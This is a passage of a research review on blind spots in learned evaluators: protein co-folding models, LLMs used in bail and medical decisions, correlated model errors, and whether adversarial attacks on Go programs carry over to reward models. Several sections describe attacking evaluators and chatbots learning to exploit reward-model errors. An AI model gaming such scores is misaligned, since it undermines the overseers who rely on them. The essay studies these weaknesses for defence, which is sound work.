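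The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because ATP stayed bound 42% of the time in the simulation. The models made clear errors on the other two alterations of the pocket. Some predicted structures had overlapping atoms. A model can also be wrong when it does react to an alteration. Chai-1 moved glucose out of the pocket after a single methyl group was added, although glucose stayed bound 81% of the time in the simulation. The simulations are themselves approximate, so the drops to zero are more reliable than the exact percentages.

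CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data. The researchers repeated the pocket alterations on the protein MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a structure that none of the models had trained on. Three models predicted the original pose correctly and kept nearly the same pose after every alteration. RoseTTAFold predicted the wrong pose even for the unaltered pocket.

They also altered the pockets of 285 protein-ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on the altered versions. More than half of the poses it had predicted correctly stayed the same. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, 78% matched the measured pose before the alterations and between 42% and 52% afterwards. AlphaFold 3 therefore changes its prediction in many cases, but its confidence does not reliably indicate whether it has done so. The researchers report no simulations for these pairs, so some of the unchanged poses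 may be correct, particularly those with glycine.

This is a blind spot as defined earlier, and the shared feature is a disrupted pocket in an otherwise familiar protein. Within that class, however, the failures seem to follow no clear pattern. Masters and colleagues could not predict which pairs would fail from the protein's family, the properties of the pocket and ligand, or the number of related training examples.

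Another blind spot appears without artificial mutations. Many proteins have a main (orthosteric) pocket, where their natural partner binds, and other (allosteric) sites, where a drug can bind and change the protein's behaviour from a distance. *Co-folding, the future of docking* tested Boltz-1, its variant Boltz-1x and two other models on 17 sets of ligands. The models placed the orthosteric ligands well but generally put the allosteric ones in the main pocket too, where binding is more common in the training data. Walters repeated the test with the newer Boltz-2 and got largely the same results (*Redoing the Boltz-1 Analysis of Orthosteric and Allosteric Ligand Cofolding with Boltz-2*).

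Boltz-1x adds physics-inspired corrections while generating a structure, and over 90% of its ligands passed standard checks for realistic geometry. This defence is limited because a ligand can have a realistic shape and still be in the wrong pocket.

### Why the predictions barely change

Masters and colleagues suggest that the models' inputs are part of the cause. Besides the protein's own sequence, most co-folding models receive the sequences of related proteins and the structures of similar ones, which a program finds by searching databases. Changing 11 of CDK2's roughly 300 amino acids probably doesn't change the search results, so much of the input and much of the prediction stay the same.

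*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) compares AlphaFold 3 with ESMFold, a model that does not use related sequences. The researchers replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing replacements that should disrupt the structure. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for proteins made of a single chain. ESMFold's predictions changed sharply between 20% and 40% replacement. In one protein with 40% replaced, the similarity to the original prediction was 0.75 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.29 for ESMFold, on a scale where 0.5 or more means the same fold.

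This fits the explanation that related sequences keep AlphaFold 3's predictions from changing, but it doesn't prove it, because the two models were also trained differently. It also doesn't show that ESMFold is more accurate, because Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with the same model's prediction for the original protein, and nobody knows what shape most of the altered proteins would take. Related proteins in nature often keep the same fold even when they differ in 40% of their amino acids, so AlphaFold 3's predictions would be reasonable for natural variation, but they are much less reasonable for changes chosen to be destructive.

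The researchers also tested 15 proteins known to switch to a different fold after particular mutations. AlphaFold 3's predictions showed little sign of the switch. Across the main set of 200 proteins, its average confidence score was still 0.62 with 20% of the amino acids replaced, just above the usual 0.6 threshold for a confident prediction.

*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions with measured changes in structure. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 had similarly limited accuracy, particularly for the most disruptive mutations. The models may therefore share a weakness, although similar average accuracy does not show that they fail on the same mutations.

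Methods for designing new proteins can exploit such errors. Feldman and colleagues describe tools that adjust a protein's sequence step by step to improve AlphaFold's prediction for it. Some of the resulting proteins are predicted to fold well but fail in the laboratory. Designers have little warning of this when destructive changes barely affect the model's prediction.

### Boltz-2 and the case for some learned physics

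In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four leading co-folding models on 2,600 structures published after the training data ended. They concluded that the models largely memorise poses, which is a common criticism of co-folding models. But these models can also place new ligands. In *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 each placed more than half of 557 new ligands of a coronavirus protein within 2 ångströms of the measured pose, though they missed common changes in the protein's shape.

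The evidence on predictions of how strongly a ligand binds is also mixed. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* tested Boltz-2 on drugs that block kinases, the family that includes CDK2, and on mutations that make kinases resistant to them. Boltz-2's predictions correlated with the measurements at about 0.81, compared with 0.53 for a baseline that used each drug's average strength. It underrated strong binders and overrated weak ones, but this systematic error is fairly harmless because it mostly preserves the ranking.

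*BoltzOmics* reports that Boltz-2 achieved correlations of 0.74 to 0.76 for unmutated proteins and 0.48 to 0.60 for mutated ones. Although it was less accurate on the mutated proteins, it still outperformed the best docking program, which reached only about 0.40. A model can fail on the alterations Masters and colleagues made, which were much more extreme than ordinary mutations, and still be useful for resistance mutations.

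*Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* reports that Boltz-2 matched or beat a computationally demanding physical simulation at picking out molecules that bind to JAK2, but did worse than basic docking for the bacterial enzyme AmpC. Boltz-2 did better when the molecules that bind resembled ones in its training data, which suggests trusting it less when they don't.

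Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn*, examined which structures Boltz-2 can produce, including ones it rarely does. A co-folding model starts from random noise and turns it into a structure step by step. Hasyim changed the noise from some step onwards, generated a new structure, and accepted it with probability

min(1, e^(V(old) − V(new))).

Here V is a penalty that grows for shapes the search has already visited often, which pushes the search toward rarer ones. Weighting each result by e^V afterwards recovers how often Boltz-2 would produce that shape without the penalty. The rarer structures included physically plausible movements of the proteins, but Boltz-2 gave much higher probability to shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. Some of its failures may come from giving the right structure too low a probability, much as Leela's policy network ranks some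 winning sacrifices too low. More sampling could then help, as search does in chess, but only if something other than the model's probabilities identifies the right structure.

Masters and colleagues recommend counting overlapping atoms, repeating predictions with different random seeds, and running physical simulations before relying on a result. *DeltaDiff* (2026) instead builds physics into the prediction of mutant structures without retraining the model, but it has only a few small test cases. Nobody seems to have attacked such a defence by retraining adversaries against it, as researchers did with each new version of KataGo.

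### How far the causes resemble those in games

The random forests' disagreements have little in common with KataGo's blind spot. They arise because the data are noisy and include only a few dozen active molecules, while KataGo trained on an enormous number of games. The random forests are more like the reward models that had too few comparisons to learn from.

Activity prediction does resemble Nim in that a small change can reverse the result. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) explains that removing a single hydrogen atom can turn a strong binder into a molecule that doesn't bind at all. But models that predict activity work because part of a molecule, unlike part of a Nim position, is often a good clue to the answer.

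KataGo's evaluation changed too much when one stone changed, whereas the co-folding models predicted nearly the same pose even after the researchers replaced every amino acid that touched the ligand. The co-folding error may arise because a database search returns the same related proteins for the altered sequence. KataGo's error cannot have this cause, because its network receives the exact position.

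KataGo and models trained on protein-ligand structures may both lack training examples that contradict a usually reliable pattern. Rings of stones rarely appeared in KataGo's early self-play. Measured protein-ligand structures show pairs that bind, because a ligand that doesn't bind leaves no pose to measure. Training on them does little to teach a model when a familiar pocket should stay empty. *Benchmarking open-source tools* describes a similar bias in activity models, which predict too much activity when their training data contain too few inactive molecules.

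For co-folding models this is still a conjecture, and Masters and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of it: the number of training examples did not predict how sensitive AlphaFold 3 was to their alterations. If the conjecture is right, self-play is only one way of producing such gaps, since co-folding models learn from structures that come from laboratories.

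## Courts and clinics: what rare errors cost when decisions matter

A laboratory can test whether a molecule binds, but a court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns what he would have done if released. Researchers therefore often test legal and medical models with consistency checks. None of these studies shows that a model outperforms the best judges or doctors at their whole job.

Judges already use such models. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* cites surveys in which most US federal judges report using AI tools in some capacity. In one case, an appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

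### Bail and human-rights decisions

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether courts should release defendants on bail. They described 1,560 real defendants by sex, age, charge and criminal record. A worse record should never help a defendant, so to test GPT-3.5 they also made five versions of each description with a worse record and five with a better one, for example by turning a misdemeanour into a felony or removing a prior conviction.

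For 78 defendants (5%), GPT-3.5 changed its decision in the wrong direction. Only ten of these changes were complete reversals, three from refusal to approval and seven from approval to refusal. The rest were moves to or from undecided, such as a move from refusal to undecided when the record had got worse. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the error rate was low because the descriptions contained so few facts that the model could apply a simple rule. The test counted only changes in the wrong direction, so a model that refused everybody bail would have made no errors.

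Their other legal experiment used a classifier that reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. It was right in 82% of test cases. The researchers had GPT-3.5 reword one fact at a time in 500 cases and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction flipped only if the classifier's original probability of a violation was close to 50%.

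The researchers then picked the fact that the classifier weighted most heavily, which they could read from inside the network. Rewording it flipped half of the findings of no violation and 7% of the findings of a violation. The number of attempts doesn't explain the difference from the random test, because they tried 30 rewordings per case there and only three here. Some rewordings may have changed the meaning slightly despite the check, which would matter more for an important fact.

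Both models are now obsolete, but later ones had similar problems with harder questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 who should win in 500 disputes from real cases. The models sometimes named different winners when asked exactly the same question again, even at the setting that minimises randomness.

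### Medical advice that changes with the wording

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that had no bearing on the illness, such as adding typos, extra spaces or dramatic language, or swapping the patient's gender. They excluded cases in which gender matters medically, which left 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, and recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

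Models also change their advice when they get the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted that variation. On average, the alterations still changed the advice about managing at home in 7.3% of cases, about seeing a clinician in 2.8%, and about tests and other resources in 3.2%. Dramatic language had the largest effect, changing 12.9% of the advice about managing at home. Extra spaces alone changed 6.4%.

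With the changes, models more often wrongly told patients to manage at home when the original advice had been to seek care. This error became about 4 percentage points more common. Overall accuracy did not change, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed the increase. The smaller Llama model, one of those tested, wrote some of the altered messages and sorted all the answers, which weakens the study, although the researchers checked its work by hand.

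Newer models are still sensitive to such details. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* describes a test on dental X-rays with 7,050 comparisons per model. Adding demographic details to the request changed the diagnosis in 14.1% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7.4% for GPT-5.4 and 3.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 changed its treatment plan most often, in 9% of comparisons. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

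*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social or demographic description. All nine models showed the same patterns, which random variation cannot explain. They recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, with no clinical reason. This is closer to a blind spot than GPT-3.5's bail errors are, because the affected cases share a recognisable feature.

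### One error in ten thousand

Suppose a model makes one error in 10,000 ordinary decisions, which is far better than the models above, and courts or hospitals use it for a million decisions a year. It would make an average of 100 errors a year. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so nearly every year will have between 70 and 130 errors. Faster care may justify a hundred unnecessary blood tests, but probably not a hundred missed heart attacks.

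Errors this rare are hard to notice. If 1,000 courts each make 1,000 of the decisions, a given court has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of seeing no error all year. Such errors are also hard to rule out in advance. A tester who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 ordinary cases in a row without an error, since 0.9999^30,000 is about 5%. The tester must also know the right answer to every case.

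The error rate is a poor guide to the number of errors once someone can choose the inputs, as the ring attacks on KataGo showed. Suppose that 1% of the people in our million cases learn a phrasing that makes the model err in their favour nine times in ten. They cause 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000 errors, and everyone else's cases add 99. It would take only 111 such people to double the original 100 errors.

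The average error rate also doesn't show whether all copies of a model err together. A model could make no errors except on one day in 10,000, when some change in the paperwork makes every copy wrong. Its long-run error rate would still be one in 10,000. But at a million decisions a year, or about 2,740 a day, neither users nor tests would find any errors for 27 years on average, and then there would be 2,740 in one day.

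Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each employer used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. All the employers were filling the same job, so some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and the 20% figure overstates the harm from shared errors.

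### Are judges and doctors more consistent?

Courts and clinics that adopted learned evaluators would be replacing human decisions that also contain errors. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger was badly hurt in a car accident, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas limits damages for pain and suffering to $250,000, while Nebraska would allow the full $750,000. The experimenters varied where the accident happened, which state's court heard the case, and which party seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 chose the correct state's law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

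An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), compared GPT-4o with 31 federal judges on an appeal in a war crimes case. When precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o always upheld the conviction, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time. The experiment's designers considered sympathy legally irrelevant.

These results are good evidence that judges are inconsistent, but weaker evidence that models are reliable. GPT-5's 200 runs were 25 repetitions of eight versions of one case, so they show little about how often it would err on other cases. Some of the judges' departures from the answer the designers expected may also have been legitimate, because one of the two courts applied a flexible standard, and Posner and Saran are not certain that this standard required that answer.

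Other research also suggests that human legal judgment is inconsistent. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagree with each other on legal questions much more than models do. It also cites a study in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after a local football team lost unexpectedly. A better-known but disputed finding is that parole boards grant fewer requests as a session wears on and more after a meal.

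The evidence from medicine is more favourable to people. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians on messages with altered gender or tone. On the original messages, GPT-4o matched the majority view of three physicians 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. When the researchers made the language more dramatic, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points.

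The researchers then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the alteration. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13. This comparison favours the physicians, because the researchers chose cases where the physicians' own answers were stable. It does show that the models reacted to changes that most physicians ignored.

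The usual reply to the argument from human inconsistency is that people's errors are more independent than a model's. A defendant who gets an unusually harsh judge can appeal to other judges, and a patient can see another doctor, but a second copy of the same model will often repeat the error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's theoretical result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would.

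We can calculate how much independence is lost. If N evaluators have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging their answers reduces the error only as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators would. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten copies are then worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters.

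Models from different companies also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of this correlation is unavoidable because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two excellent forecasters who both gave 50% to every coin toss would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline an analyst chooses.

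Human errors are not independent either. In the car accident experiment, the law required the lower damages limit for 46% of the judges, but only 31% applied it. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges disliked such limits. An appeal to another judge who also disliked them would not correct the error.

People also contradict themselves, which I think is a good reason not to reject a model merely because it sometimes does. But this doesn't justify assuming that a model with a lower average error rate is safer, because that rate doesn't account for deliberate exploitation or the chance that thousands of decisions go wrong together.

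### What different safeguards catch

A court could give the model several versions of each case and send the case to a judge if the answers conflict. Using Fluri and colleagues' ten versions per defendant, this would have flagged the 78 contradictory cases and required eleven queries per decision. It would also catch many of the changes in answers caused by typos or a dramatic tone. It would miss any error that all the versions share, and in forecasting, consistency is only a moderate guide to accuracy. The legal and clinical studies measured how often models fail such checks, but not how many wrong decisions the checks would prevent.

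If a second model erred independently at the same rate of one in 10,000, both would be wrong in about one case in 100 million. If it erred in half the cases the first got wrong, it would miss 50 of the 100 yearly errors. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

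A second model is more likely to disagree with the first when the decision is close. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* found that agreement between models was near chance on four difficult hospital decisions. A doctor can take such disagreement as a sign that the answer is uncertain, but it doesn't show which model is right. Anyone who relies on a second model should first test both on cases with known answers to measure how often they are wrong on the same ones.

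One way to use more computation is to ask a model the same question several times, which reveals random variation in its answers. In those hospital cases, individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time over five identical requests. But repetition cannot remove an error that recurs in every run, and some errors in Go and chess persisted even with enormous amounts of search.

Longer reasoning has had mixed results. Posner and Saran found that the newest reasoning models followed the law most often, but those models also differ from older ones in other ways. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested the same model with and without extra computation on medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). It scored agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude scored 0.35 with a plain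 request and 0.29 with either extended reasoning or repeated sampling. The margins of error overlap, so the extra computation may not have done harm, but it showed no benefit.

A human reviewer can notice errors that several models share, but when errors are rare, review can add more than it removes. Suppose a reviewer catches all 100 errors in a million decisions but wrongly overturns 1% of the correct ones. That replaces 100 errors with about 10,000. If the model instead erred in 10% of cases, the same reviewer would remove 100,000 errors and add 9,000. Human review of every case therefore makes most sense while models are fairly unreliable. With a very accurate model, it would be better to review only cases that another check has flagged.

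The reviewer also needs to see the original evidence. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. Changes of gender and tone affected the models more, but rewriting a case as an AI-generated conversation or summary affected the students more. With these rewritten cases, the students recommended more self-care and fewer tests, and with summaries they also agreed less with one another. A doctor who checks a model's advice against a model's summary may therefore introduce a new error. The experiments tested people and models separately, so they do not show how well a doctor and a model would perform together.

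Limiting who can choose the inputs is the most direct protection against deliberate exploitation, but courts can't do this fully because the parties have a right to make their case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much a ruling depends on who writes the arguments. They had four language models write arguments for both sides of 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed. The judges were 20 set-ups of language models, some of which were also advocates. Although each advocate argued for randomly assigned sides, the strongest beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

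The large commercial models were less easily swayed than many others, but the stronger advocate still won 66% to 79% of the time. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some models resisted persuasion because they could not tell strong arguments from weak ones, so resistance does not necessarily make a model a better judge. The experiment had no human judges for comparison, and good lawyers presumably sway human judges too.

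A court could still limit how often someone may resubmit a case, and keep the model's scores and weights private so that nobody can use them to search for errors. Fluri and colleagues needed access to the human-rights classifier's internals to find which fact to reword. Secrecy would protect less against an attack that carries over from a similar public model, or one that people can learn and repeat by hand, as they did with KataGo. None of these legal or clinical studies tested these measures.

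## Which experiments would show that the errors share a cause

The researchers who attacked KataGo chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They reasoned that if it had a serious weakness, other systems probably had one too. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, an essay from their institute, FAR.AI, concludes that an attacker with moderate resources can probably exploit every current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task.

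### The argument from Go

The argument starts from the claim that Go is a favourable setting for robustness, meaning resistance to attack. Since the best Go programs fail anyway, evaluators in most other settings, which are less favourable, should fail too. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, applied this argument to chatbots in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*. He said that if researchers can't fix the problem in a game as simple as Go, they have little prospect of soon fixing similar problems in ChatGPT, such as prompts that get it to give harmful answers.

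This is a prediction that attacks will succeed in other settings, not that the errors there will have the same cause. But it still depends on why Go programs fail. If the reason is peculiar to their training, then Go is not an easier version of the other settings, and failure in Go is weak evidence about them.

Tseng and colleagues call Go favourable for three reasons. Go programs are much stronger than people, unlike most other systems. An attacker has at most 362 legal moves per turn, while someone attacking a reward model can write any text. And in Go, good play and resistance to attack are the same goal. Image classifiers often have to give up some accuracy on ordinary pictures to resist manipulated ones. FAR.AI's essay cites a defence that lowered accuracy on a set of face pictures from 99.4% to 94%.

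These reasons are weaker than they look. Even with only a few hundred possible moves per turn, a player can follow a plan that takes more than a hundred turns, as the ring attack does. The KataGo network that went through nine rounds of defence lost some of its general strength, even though a perfect Go player would have no weakness to exploit.

Self-play may also be a poor way to train. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real programs have no such guarantee. In the online discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wang's team said that some specialists in multi-agent learning consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play fails. They also allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Reward models learn from human comparisons, so a cause specific to self-play would not affect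 them.

Nobody disputes that the Go programs fail, but there is some doubt about how much of the evidence is independent. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) say that Timbers's team found a different exploit in a private copy of AlphaZero, and they call this strong evidence that AlphaZero's approach is intrinsically vulnerable. In the comments, the writer Gwern asked how they knew the exploits were different. Gleave had relied mainly on a picture of one final position, without a record of the moves. Gwern then noticed that an early version of the Timbers paper described an error about passing at the end of the game, which sounded like the first, easily patched attack on KataGo. Whether or not the exploits were different, KataGo and AlphaZero use the same method, so we can't use the comparison to learn about evaluators trained in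 other ways.

### Do reward models need to resist attack?

The claim that other settings are less favourable has met the most resistance. A critic who commented on FAR.AI's essay argued that a reward model only needs to be right about the answers the chatbot currently gives, not every possible answer. When the chatbot learns to exploit an error, people see the bad answers, their new comparisons correct the reward model, and training continues. On this view, a fragile reward model means developers need more human comparisons, but it doesn't make the method fail. The critic added that larger models seem to need fewer comparisons, so the problem should shrink.

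Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary chatbot training. But he replied that the extra cost could be enormous if the reward model did not generalise from corrections and people had to fix most errors one by one. He also saw no reason why these incidental corrections would work better than deliberate adversarial training, which had left other systems vulnerable. People also can't correct answers too complex for them to judge.

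Over nine rounds of defence in Go, each correction worked against the latest attack but not the next one, which supports Gleave's worry about generalisation. The critic could still be right, because a chatbot penalised for drift has much less freedom than a Go adversary.

Gleave proposed a procedure that could measure how much extra human feedback developers need because the reward model is fragile. Developers would train a chatbot against the current reward model, collect human comparisons of its answers and retrain the reward model. They would then return the chatbot to its earlier state and repeat these steps until people approved of the result. The measure would be the number of comparisons needed beyond those used in ordinary training. If that number stayed small as chatbots improved, the critic would be right about the systems that matter most to developers.

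### Five possible causes

The errors described so far have at least five possible causes, and more than one may be at work in the same evaluator.

| Possible cause | What should reduce the errors | Where else they should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play never visits the positions | training against varied opponents | other programs trained by self-play |
| Networks have difficulty learning the function | a better input format or written intermediate steps | tasks that depend on an exact combination of many inputs |
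| The network learned a local rule that fails on larger shapes | varied examples on which the rule fails | tasks where a similar shortcut nearly always works |
| Optimisation selects inputs that the evaluator overrates | less optimisation, or a second evaluator with independent errors | any imperfect score that someone optimises |
| Neural networks are fragile in general | possibly much larger networks | all neural networks |

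Wu's explanation of the ring error combines two of these. Adding up liberties from stone to stone is a simple rule that works for any group that branches like a tree, but it counts a ring's liberties more than once. To avoid this, the network would have to track which points it had already counted.

Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simpler rule is almost always good enough. In early 2023, he was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly a convolutional network combined with too few examples. He had also edited positions so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a connected loop but still surrounded the group inside. The error disappeared, so surrounding a group is not enough to cause it.

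The transformer also failed, so the error doesn't require convolution, but a transformer could learn the simpler rule too. Neither version explains the gift attack, which involves no rings.

If the errors arise instead because a function such as parity is hard to learn, more examples may not help, even if every label is correct. Selection by an optimiser explains how an error is found and why it does damage, but not why the evaluator made it. Such selection also applies to scores that no network produced, including those from chemists' docking formulas.

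General fragility is the hardest cause to test, since any failure of any network seems to confirm it. Gwern's version does predict how large a robust network must be. Some theoretical work suggests that a network needs many more parameters to be robust than to be accurate, and Gwern guessed that Go might require around 100 billion, about 1,000 times as many as KataGo has. The guess is very rough because it assumes that Go is about as hard as recognising the objects in a standard set of photographs. Attacks have succeeded against reward models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters, but those results don't refute the prediction, because judging text may require more parameters than Go.

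### Equal test scores, different errors

Researchers can learn something about the causes of errors by training several copies of an evaluator and checking whether they make the same ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. These models may still behave very differently on new kinds of input.

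D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink did help predict the label. Every accurate copy of that classifier should rely on ink, whereas copies from an underspecified procedure should make different errors.

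In one study, researchers trained copies of a model that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies had equal scores on familiar data, but they behaved differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. This happened in every field the researchers tried, including medical imaging and predictions from health records. If two copies each fail on 10% of a stress test and their errors are unrelated, both will fail on the same input only about 1% of the time. If they share every error, that overlap will be the full 10%.

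Reward models often show the pattern of underspecification. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar data, especially when their underlying language models had been trained from different random seeds. The disagreement tended to grow when the researchers optimised a chatbot against one of the reward models, because the chatbot learned to give answers which that particular model scored highly. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models scored the same answers differently even though they had a common foundation and were trained on the same 50,000 or so comparisons. The differences could not be explained by a constant shift, which would leave the rankings unchanged.

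Wu ran three separately trained programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on ring positions, and all of them misjudged the positions badly. An accident of one training run therefore can't explain the ring error. The error also differs somewhat from the ink example, because a network that judged rings correctly would play ordinary games just as well. More likely, something these programs have in common makes the wrong rule easier to learn.

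This is some evidence that KataGo's ring error and the errors specific to individual reward models have different causes. It doesn't apply to every reward-model error, because all five models that Fein's team tested showed a preference for confident wrong answers. Researchers should therefore compare specific kinds of error rather than whole evaluators.

Averaging several reward models can help find the errors they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging enough unbiased, independent reward models prevents a chatbot from exploiting their individual errors. But developers often build reward models from the same language model, so the reward models may share errors that averaging cannot remove.

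For such comparisons, it is better to show each evaluator the same inputs than to count how often an attack succeeds. An experienced Go player who commented on Gleave's article observed that the adversary had memorised its victim's habits. Even after reaching a winning position, it often made several mistakes that its usual victim would not punish. Another program with the same misjudgment could happen to punish those mistakes and escape. This may be why the attack won so few games against Leela Zero, even though that program misjudges rings just as badly.

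### Changing one thing at a time

Tseng and colleagues changed the network and kept self-play. No one has yet run the reverse experiment, which would train one copy of KataGo's network by ordinary self-play and an equally strong copy against varied opponents. Wang and colleagues also suggest methods designed to approximate unexploitable play. One of these has worked in Stratego, a board game with a game tree 10^175 times larger than Go's.

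If only the self-play copy misjudged rings, and newly trained attackers failed against the other copy, self-play would be the likely cause. The Go results would then be much weaker evidence about reward models. If both copies misjudged rings, a local rule or a general weakness of networks would become a more likely cause.

The training data can make such a test inconclusive. Gleave's team tried convolutional networks that combined information from a wider area of the board at each layer, and the ring problem did not improve. But they trained these networks on KataGo's old self-play games, which came from programs that already had the error. The networks might have learned the error from those games even if their design would otherwise have prevented it.

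Researchers also need to search each evaluator equally hard for errors before calling one more exploitable. The main attack on KataGo used hundreds of times as much computation as one of the attacks on reward models, so their success rates are not comparable. A fairer comparison would give each attacker the same share of its target's training compute and report success rates at several budgets. Tseng and colleagues propose measures that can also apply outside Go: whether a person would have avoided the error, how much computation it takes to train a successful attacker, and how much extra computation the target needs to correct itself.

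A proposed cause becomes much more convincing if someone uses it to predict a class of errors before anyone looks for them. When Gleave began his project, about half of the people who commented on it told him he was very unlikely to find a weakness in the Go programs, and the other half thought weaknesses obviously existed. He later wished he had recorded their predictions in a survey. One reader of the published results called the ring attack "a curiosity at best" and expected new training to fix it, which had not happened by May 2024. Gwern's suggestion that convolutions were to blame was more useful because a test could disprove it. Gwern withdrew the suggestion in the comments on *Beyond the Board* after the transformer result.

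Wu's explanation suggests a prediction for chemistry, where some networks score a molecule by passing information from atom to atom along its bonds. Rings of 12 or more atoms are much rarer in drugs than rings of five or six. If such a network learned a rule that fails on large loops, it should misjudge molecules with these large rings more often than equally rare molecules without them. If it misjudged both equally often, rarity alone would be enough to explain the errors.

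Another test is to repair one class of error using only examples of that class, then check whether a second class also decreases. It should if the repair removed a shared cause. KataGo's ring training did not protect it from the gift attack. By contrast, training a reward model to give paraphrases equal scores also made it more resistant to other kinds of rewriting. If the second class doesn't decrease, that is weak evidence of separate causes, because the repair may have fixed only the examples without removing the cause.

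### A test of one shared cause

A shortcut that the training data rarely contradict is the easiest to manipulate of the causes that could affect both Go programs and reward models. Both self-play games and human comparisons can have few examples that contradict a shortcut. To test this cause, researchers need tasks whose answers they can check, such as the safety of groups on an 11-by-11 Go board and solutions to school maths problems.

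In Go, the exceptions to the shortcut would be vulnerable rings of many sizes and shapes. For the reward model, researchers would create a shortcut by putting nearly all correct solutions in one format and nearly all wrong ones in another. The exceptions would be wrong solutions in the format used for correct ones.

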